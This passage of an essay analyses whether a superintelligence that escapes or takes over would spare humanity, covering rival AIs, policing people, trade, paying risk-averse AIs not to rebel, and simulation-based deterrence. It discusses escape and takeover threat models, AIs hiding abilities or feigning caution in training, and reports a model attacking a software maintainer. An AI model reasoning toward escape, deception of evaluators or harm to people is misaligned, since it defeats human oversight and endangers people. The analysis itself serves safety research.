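In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, an AI can approach each task either by reasoning about the reward or by using a skill specific to that task, and the approach that earns more reward becomes more common. Reasoning about the reward can win because it works better from the start or because the AI improves at it faster. With enough variety in training, it can become dominant even if the AI hardly ever reasons this way at first. The model assumes that getting better at one approach never helps with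 the other, which its author admits is probably unrealistic. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between tasks, so habits that spread this way need not be sinister.

The same reasoning could apply to gathering resources, if doing so helped with enough of the training tasks. Training would not favour ignoring the task to think about something else, because that would get no reward on any of them. A model could still have a distant goal and work hard so that its developers kept it, but it would need an extra step of reasoning to see that the work served the goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training could plausibly produce reward-seeking partly because it is a simple goal that needs no such step.

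Experiments have produced conflicting evidence about how general the effect is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied Højmark and colleagues' experiment to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the growing preference for the grader seen in o3. The two models may have been trained differently, or the method may not have worked on Olmo.

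### People could build a rival

The prospect of a successor gives an AI that has withdrawn a reason to come back. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people alone might be no match for a superintelligence, but that they could build another one that was. He thinks the first AI would find it easier to kill people than to protect all its machinery from whatever they built, or to watch for every attempt to build a rival while clever people tried to evade it.

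This risk could matter to the AI far more than Earth's sunlight does. Suppose there is a 1% chance that people will build a rival, and that the rival would take half the resources the first AI could otherwise have. By leaving people free, the AI would lose an average of 0.5% of those resources. Christiano guessed that it could gain at most about a billionth more resources by killing people, so in this example the risk of a rival adds five million times as much to *L* as forgoing that gain does.

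A real rival might take much less than half, depending on how far behind it started. An AI that already controlled most of the Sun's output would have little to fear from one that started fifty years later in a data centre. But the AI in the woods could not defend its solar panel against an ambitious superintelligence, and the panel is all it has. An AI with very modest wants might therefore have a stronger reason to interfere with human research than one that had taken over the solar system.

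An AI could also prevent a rival without killing people. In a comment on Soares's essay, Christiano wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and be almost certain that people would never seriously inconvenience it. Another commenter suggested assigning several superintelligent police to each person, and thought they would need little energy compared with an AI society's resources. If each person had three police that each ran on 100 watts, as a human body does, they would use 2.4 terawatts in total, which is less than a hundredth of a trillionth of the Sun's output.

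It is also nearly 40 times the power that all of today's data centres use, so a new AI could not obtain that much. But it might only need to watch the large data centres where companies currently train the most capable models, and the few factories that make the chips. If better methods made it possible to build a superintelligence on a home computer, the AI would have to watch every home.

Soares's argument is most convincing for an AI that is still fairly weak. Christiano accepts that such an AI might find it hard to be sure people were no threat without killing them. A stronger AI could spare the resources to police people, and even very slight concern for them would make it prefer policing them to killing them. An AI with no concern for people at all would still have a reason to kill them, because it would then not need to police them.

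### Would people under such policing be unaffected?

The lightest form of policing would be a single rule against building another superintelligence. The AI might disable any data centre large enough to train one and otherwise ignore people. Most would go on working, voting and raising children as before, although scientists might lose some useful computers. People might even choose the rule themselves, since Yudkowsky wants an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. But people could not repeal the AI's rule as they could a treaty, so this would be a borderline case of withdrawal.

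Three police for each person would be much more intrusive. Elections and businesses might continue, but nobody could hold a private conversation. The AI would also have to decide what counted as preparing to build a rival. It would object to a secret chip factory, but it might also object to a mathematics lecture or a mission to mine the Moon. In the exchange about his essay, Soares mentions a future in which humanity is confined to the solar system and "shackled forever to a low tech level". He thinks this unlikely, and the commenter who suggested the police replied that an AI could avoid both restrictions while giving up little. If it imposed them anyway, it would be controlling where people could live and what technology they could have.

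How much of ordinary life the AI had to control would therefore depend on how easy it was to build a superintelligence. If it moved far away, it would also have to leave guards near Earth or risk learning about a rival too late.

### A few days' lead

Several powerful AIs could endanger people even if all of them were willing to leave Earth alone. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A society of AIs as a whole loses very little by slowing down, but an AI that is fighting a rival may lose a great deal.

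Suppose two AIs are equally strong, and each one's industry doubles every week. If both pause for three days to avoid damaging Earth, they lose less than two parts in a trillion of the universe they could have reached, and each still gets half of the rest. If only one pauses, the other ends up 2^(3/7), or about 1.35, times as large. The AI that paused then gets 43% instead of 50% if they divide everything in proportion to their size, and nothing if the larger AI can destroy it.

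An AI that was willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people would not accept losing far more to a rival. Two competing AIs might each prefer that both paused, but each would do better by hurrying, whatever the other did. They might also take power stations and factories from people, because a small early advantage could decide who won. An AI that had withdrawn from the contest could not protect people from this unless it was strong enough to stop the others.

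Soares replied that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily. That would shorten the dangerous period, but an AI that expected the first few days to decide the outcome would have even less reason to spend them being careful.

### Selection among AIs

Even without a war, AIs that gather resources could come to matter more than those that do not. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber expects people to give AIs many different goals, and thinks that physics and the available resources will eventually determine which goals help AIs multiply and become dominant. He said the survivors will then define which values are good, "since only survivors promote their values."

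Suppose 100 AIs have one machine each. Ninety-nine are content with that, and the other doubles its machines every year. After ten years it has 1,024 machines, about 91% of the total. The other 99 haven't failed by their own standards, but a prediction of the future based on the typical AI would have been badly wrong.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that natural selection will act on AIs well before any of them leaves human control, because it works on anything that varies, passes on its traits and differs in how well it spreads. He expects companies to give AIs different goals and limits. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will tend to make more money, and competitors will copy it. Companies will also hand over more decisions to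 AIs, because companies that don't will fall behind. Even if some developers build AIs that care about people, he expects less scrupulous AIs to outcompete them. AI generations could also be very short, which would leave people little time to notice and correct the trend.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry takes the argument from natural selection more seriously than instrumental convergence. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he writes that natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish, aggressive creatures, and that it works in computers as well as in living things. But he doubts that AI will evolve this way. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents take more control of it. Wild animals survive by looking after themselves, but people bred the dogs whose behavior they liked. In his Foresight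 Institute talk *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry suggests that people could breed AIs to be helpful and unaggressive in the same way, even in a highly competitive market.

The comparison with dog breeding is a good reply as long as people do the choosing and can see what they are choosing. If reward-seeking looks like helpfulness in training, they may select for it by mistake. They would also no longer do the selecting once AIs could copy themselves. The comparison doesn't help the case for withdrawal either, because a shepherd doesn't breed from a dog that ignores the sheep. An AI that withdrew to think about mathematics would do badly under domestication, which favours AIs that serve people, and under natural selection, which favours AIs that spread.

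An AI that spreads into space while sparing Earth does much better. If its growth depends on how much sunlight it collects, and it gives up only the one part in 2.2 billion that reaches Earth, a rival that takes everything would have to double about 2.2 billion times to become twice as large as the AI that spared Earth. Going from one star to 10²¹ stars takes only about 70 doublings, so selection against sparing Earth would be almost zero. Selection against restraint would be strong in the early years, when nearly everything an AI could use is on Earth.

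### What could hold the others back

A single dominant AI would end both the races and the selection, because it would have no competitors. If it copied itself exactly, including its goals, later versions would not vary enough for selection to change them. One reader of the interview with Schmidhuber noticed that he expected many AIs to compete, but also thought an AI might well improve itself to far beyond human intelligence within days, in which case the first to do so might take over before the others caught up. But a dominant AI would have to keep people from building its replacement, so one that truly ignored them might not stay dominant for long.

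AIs could also end a race by agreement, if each could check that the others were keeping to it. Copies of one model might find it easy to agree, as the cooperation among the Hugging Face attackers suggests. AIs that had different goals and came from rival companies would have less reason to trust one another. Members of any agreement would also have to make newcomers join, or an AI built the following year could ignore it and overtake them. They would therefore share a reason to watch what people were building.

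Limits that people enforced on themselves would do more than either of these. If no company could build a second superintelligence, the first would not have to fear a successor or race a rival. It would still have to believe that people would enforce the limits for as long as it cared about the future, and it might trust itself more to enforce them. Whether the two sides could make a reliable bargain is a separate problem. People would also have to want the limits enough to give up the profits from a new AI. A failed attack by a superintelligence might persuade them, but if one left quietly for the asteroids, its developers might conclude that building another would be just as safe.

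## Could people and an AI agree to leave each other alone?

When fighting would hurt both sides, they can often do better by making a deal. People might offer an AI work, goods or a peaceful exit, and the AI might leave Earth to them in return. Whatever people offer adds to *G* in the test, so a good enough deal could protect them even from an AI that cared nothing about them.

### Hot dogs and buns

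The usual reason to expect such deals is comparative advantage, a principle that economists credit to David Ricardo. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
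| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But in the time each takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5, so Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hot dog. Sylvania therefore makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, while Freedonia makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns. They swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, and both have time to spare.

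This arithmetic compares trading with not trading, but omits the option of taking the other country's resources by force. Freedonia saves one hour by trading. If it could save five hours by seizing Sylvania's farmland, it would be better off doing that. Yudkowsky points out that European settlers did not always gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, and that people sent horses to glue factories once the horses' work was worth less than their hay.

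Human workers also need land to grow their food, and an AI could use that land for solar panels instead. Crops typically turn less than 1% of sunlight into food, so feeding a 100-watt human body takes more than 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels that convert a fifth of the light would turn 10,000 watts of sunlight into 2,000 watts of electricity. An AI that could easily take the land would gain from keeping a worker only if the worker was more useful to it than the computers and robots that 2,000 watts could run.

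Trade is therefore most likely to protect people when taking is risky, or when the AI has little use for what they own.

### Ants and bees

People who doubt that an AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade with Ants*, thinks this comparison is misleading. Ants could do many jobs that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or checking for smoke inside walls, and nobody can force them to do these jobs. She guesses that a colony of a million ants could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about $5 worth of food a day. Human cleaners cost around $35 an hour.

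Grace thinks people don't trade with ants because people can't tell ants what they want or what they would give in return. If people could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both sides would benefit. An AI could talk to people, so it would not have this problem.

She admits that the comparison is less encouraging in another way, because ants can do things that people can't, whereas an AI may eventually do everything that people can. But even someone with no useful skills can offer to get out of the way. An AI that wanted a desert for its solar panels could pay people to move, and both sides would avoid a fight. Paying them would make sense for the AI only while it was less trouble than driving them out.

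Some people expect more than occasional deals and hope for mutualism, a relationship in which two species benefit each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander near their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away, and the monkeys seem to help the wolves catch rodents. Humans and bees are a more unequal pair. Someone considering the future of bees 12,000 years ago might have feared that humans would one day wipe them out. Humans became very powerful, but they learned that bees pollinate their crops, so they now have a reason to protect bees. An AI might find a similar use for people, or keep them in case it found one later.

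*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that happy, healthy and free people are not the most efficient way to achieve almost any goal. A human and a chess program playing together do better than a human alone but worse than the program alone. If an AI wanted a variety of opinions, it could design many different AI minds, which would vary more than people do and use less energy. Bees are safe partly because people have found no cheap replacement for them, and a superintelligence would be much better at finding replacements.

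Mutualism would not necessarily leave people in control either. Beekeepers, for example, decide where the hives go and take some of the honey. Some supporters of the argument accept that an AI might in effect farm people, and hope that people would flourish anyway. Even if people did flourish, they would not be running their own affairs.

### A sure reward or a chance at everything

While an AI could still lose a fight, people can offer it something besides their labour: a reward for not starting one. Salamon gave an early example in her talk on risk-averse AIs. A new AI, still confined, wonders whether to escape. It thinks it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance of getting caught and shut down. If it cooperates, it gets a smaller but surer reward. It tries to escape if:

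0.8 × *U*(universe) + 0.2 × *U*(shutdown) > *U*(reward)

If the universe is worth 1 to the AI and shutdown is worth 0, a guaranteed reward must be worth at least 0.8 for the AI to cooperate. An AI that values every extra star equally would need at least four fifths of the universe. But if the AI has a limited goal that the reward would fully meet, the reward is worth 1 and the AI cooperates.

Many agents could fall between these extremes. An agent is risk-averse in resources if it values each extra unit less than the last, and so prefers a sure modest amount to a gamble on a huge one. Salamon mentions that most people apparently prefer a happy ordinary life to a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting 10¹⁰⁰ years. If people and the AI are both risk-averse, both would rather split the universe than toss a coin for all of it.

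*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, proposes training AIs to have this trait in case they turn out to be misaligned. Developers could then pay them not to rebel. The example in the report uses this utility function, where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments:

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

The first $100 gives the AI a utility of 0.63, and no amount of money can raise it above 1. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 50% chance of a successful rebellion, which would make it almost unimaginably rich, and that failure would leave it with nothing. Rebelling then has an expected utility of 0.5. Suppose it also thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. It prefers a promised payment of *x* dollars if:

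0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5

This simplifies to e^(−0.01*x*) < 1/51, so the payment has to be more than ln(51)/0.01, or a little over $393. MacAskill and Thornley round this to $394. If the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

A risk-neutral AI, which values every extra dollar equally, would want more than half the universe even if it trusted people completely. If it thought there was only a 51% chance that they would pay, it would want 98%. The same calculation gives the price of peace for other beliefs the AI might have:

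| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay | Payment for the risk-averse AI | Share of the universe for a risk-neutral AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | $81 | 56% |
| 50% | 51% | $393 | 98% |
| 90% | 95% | $294 | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | No payment is enough | No share is enough |

As the last row shows, the bargain works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. Even unlimited wealth has a utility of 1, so a 95% chance of it is worth less than a 99% chance of victory. MacAskill and Thornley accept that their plan would fail with an extremely powerful AI. They hope people could use it with earlier AIs, paying them to help align later ones.

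This makes payment less useful for permanently keeping an AI out of human affairs. An AI that could cross the solar system and build its own factories would probably also be nearly certain of winning a fight with people. People would have to make the deal before then, and it would have to hold as the AI grew stronger.

### Would the price stay low?

The AI's risk aversion doesn't have to match the formula exactly. If the AI were 10,000 times less risk-averse, the payment in the example would rise to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. MacAskill and Thornley argue that a superintelligence's work would be worth much more than that. But too much risk aversion could cause trouble, because an extremely cautious AI might steal $10 if it was 99% sure of getting away with it, rather than wait for a larger payment that might never come.

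A bigger problem is that developers can train an AI only on small gambles, not on real chances to conquer the world. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests training with prizes below $1,000 and testing with prizes up to $100,000. In early experiments with language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. This is encouraging, but a model's answers about a hypothetical takeover may not predict what it would do with a real opportunity. An ambitious AI could also pretend to be cautious during training.

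In the discussion after the report, one critic suggested that a cautious AI might take its wages until it was strong enough to be sure of victory. A bolder AI might try too early and fail, which would give people clear evidence of the danger. Thornley replied that such an AI would be unlikely to try unless it had a real chance of success, so people would take a serious risk to get that evidence. They could learn about a cautious AI's goals more safely by giving it money to donate to a particular charity and seeing whether it spent the money on something else.

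Other critics thought a cautious AI might see people as the main risk, because people could take its savings or shut it down at any time. Over many years, this danger could exceed that of one escape attempt. Thornley answered that an AI with this utility function cares almost entirely about its next $400 or so, however much it already has. At $10 a day, it would earn that in 40 days and would be unlikely to lose everything before then, whereas an escape attempt could fail at once.

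That answer depends heavily on the AI having these unusual preferences. An AI that expected to spend 10,000 years mapping Andromeda would care whether people might interrupt it in year 9,000. It might accept $394 for one day's peace and still want to escape eventually. It would leave people alone for the whole project only if it believed they wouldn't interfere.

### Why a stronger side's promise may be worthless

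The political scientist James Fearon asked a similar question about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War brings losses to both sides, so both should prefer a settlement that gives them about what they would expect to win by fighting. Fearon argued that one reason they still fight is that they can't always commit to a settlement, especially when one side is becoming stronger.

Suppose people and an AI are dividing 100 units of resources. The winner of a fight gets all of them, but fighting uses up 10 units for each side. This year the AI has a 30% chance of winning. If they fight, people expect 70 − 10 = 60 units and the AI expects 30 − 10 = 20. Any settlement that gives people between 60 and 80 units leaves both sides better off than a fight would.

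By next year the AI will have a 95% chance of winning, so it will expect 85 units from a fight and refuse any settlement that leaves people more than 15. People who foresee this would do better to fight now for an expected 60 than to accept 70 this year and at most 15 from then on. The AI would be willing to promise them 70 forever, because the remaining 30 is more than the 20 it expects from fighting now, but next year it will have no reason to keep that promise.

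Nobody in this example is making a mistake or wants to hurt anyone. Fearon also pointed out that each side knows its own strength better than the other does and may have a reason to misrepresent it. An AI that hid its abilities in tests could make people think they had more time to bargain than they did.

The AI has reasons to distrust people too. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, note that under current law an AI is the property of the company that built it. If the AI's goals overlapped with the company's by 40%, the company would do better to replace it with one whose goals overlapped by 80%. An AI that knows this has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would benefit from peace but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

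Threatening the AI with punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down. A legal right to stay switched on might not help much either, because people can't prove they will still respect it when the AI is more dangerous, and because the right benefits the AI only by making people worse off. Courts couldn't enforce an agreement between people and the AI not to destroy each other, because if either side broke it, there might be nobody left to bring a case.

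### Many small contracts

Salib and Goldstein propose a more modest set of rights that would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for certain kinds of harm, as companies can. People might then give an AI computing time for its own projects in exchange for a cure for one kind of cancer. A court could enforce a contract of that size, and each successful exchange would give both sides a reason to make another.

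Future trade could give an AI a reason to keep the peace. Suppose trade with people is worth 1 unit a year to the AI, and the AI values each year 95% as much as the one before. All its future trade is then worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 units. Suppose also that a successful takeover would be worth 30 units but end the trade, and a failed one would leave the AI with nothing. A takeover attempt with a 50% chance of success is worth 15 units on average, so the AI keeps trading, but one with a 90% chance is worth 27, so the AI attacks.

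Peace therefore becomes less secure as the AI grows stronger and as people have less to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to sell for longer than many assume. Even an AI that was better at every job might hire people for simpler ones, because its own time would be too valuable to spend on them. This argument, which again relies on comparative advantage, holds only while hiring people is more attractive to the AI than using their land and energy directly.

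A commentary for the Institute for Law & AI compares its proposed rights for AI with those of companies and nation-states, and suggests that such rights could reduce the danger from AI in the same way that rights reduce conflict between people and between countries. This is reasonable for an AI roughly as powerful as a large company. But a company needs people to run it, and a court can fine or imprison them. A court would have little power over a superintelligence that could defeat the police and the army.

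Even so, such rights could help an AI to leave peacefully. At present, an AI that wanted to move to the asteroids would have to escape from its owner, who would lose a valuable product and might suspect that it was planning an attack. An AI with property rights could earn money, buy its own computers and pay for a rocket. Until the launch, a court could also penalize it by confiscating its property. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AIs might use their earnings to gain power over people, but think this is less likely than it seems because the same rights give AIs a stake in peace.

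Developers could start with weaker arrangements. *Risk-Averse AIs* mentions honesty policies for AI companies, teams whose job is to pay AIs, and a charitable trust with a legal duty to fulfil the AIs' reasonable requests. A record of small payments over years would be some evidence that people keep their promises. But companies control nearly everything their AIs see, and researchers often make fake offers in experiments, so an AI may find it hard to tell which offers are real.

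People would have little to offer an AI that had already left and could supply itself. They could promise not to follow it or build a rival, but governments change every few years, and the AI might want a commitment that lasts millions of years.

### Planets for good behaviour

A superintelligence that no longer needed people might still spare them if it thought somebody more powerful would judge it later. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes how humanity could try to make it think so. If people build an aligned superintelligence and settle much of the universe, they could run many detailed simulations of societies about to create powerful AI. Whenever a simulated AI took over and spared its simulated humans, the people running the simulation would reward it with ten planets in the real universe. An AI that harmed its simulated humans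 would get at most a computer to run on.

An AI that took over the actual Earth would not know whether it was in one of these simulations. Suppose it wants as many planets as possible and thinks there is a probability *q* that it is. Sparing people would lose it one planet if its world was real and gain it ten if its world was a simulation. It should spare them if:

10*q* > 1 − *q*

This is true whenever *q* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. But the AI would lose more than one planet if sparing people delayed its expansion. If it lost a twelfth of a galaxy by waiting a month, and *q* were 10%, the reward would have to be at least nine times that, or three quarters of a galaxy. A civilisation with billions of galaxies could give that much, though it would have to reward every simulated AI that behaved well.

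Matolcsi wants the AI to rewrite itself so that it will never harm people, before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real. Otherwise it could behave well only until it was sure that nobody was watching. He would also want it to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, and to step in if people were about to wipe themselves out. The AI would come close to withdrawing, since people would otherwise live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, but it would still rule them lightly.

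Nate Soares argued earlier that people can't fool a superintelligence with simulations built on today's technology. Matolcsi agrees, but his simulators are people's descendants, who would have far better technology and aligned superintelligences to help them.

Soares also doubts that these descendants would have enough resources to provide the rewards. They could do so only in futures where humanity succeeds, which may be extremely rare. If success depended on 75 coin tosses all landing the right way, it would happen about once in 4 × 10²² times. Only about 10²¹ stars are within reach, so trading all of them away in the successful futures would not secure even one star in each of the others. Matolcsi doesn't believe the chances are anywhere near that small. He also thinks the calculation could start from 200 years ago, when history could still have taken many other courses.

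Even if the descendants had the resources for this, they might prefer to use their galaxies for something else. Matolcsi says he would contribute from his own share, and thinks a few people like him would be enough. The AI would still have to guess what its simulators wanted. If some simulators might reward it for sparing people and others for something different, the AI would have to decide which were more likely to exist. Matolcsi thinks a simulation of Earth is at least as likely to come from humanity's friendly descendants as from an AI that had replaced them, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate this.

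Doubt about whether the world is real also might not make an AI kinder. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked the software maintainer, it treated that doubt as an excuse, since a simulated person could not be harmed. Claude Opus 5.5, however, may have held back partly because it suspected a test. Matolcsi's plan needs an AI that becomes more careful when in doubt, then gives up its freedom to harm people before it can find out whether its world is real.
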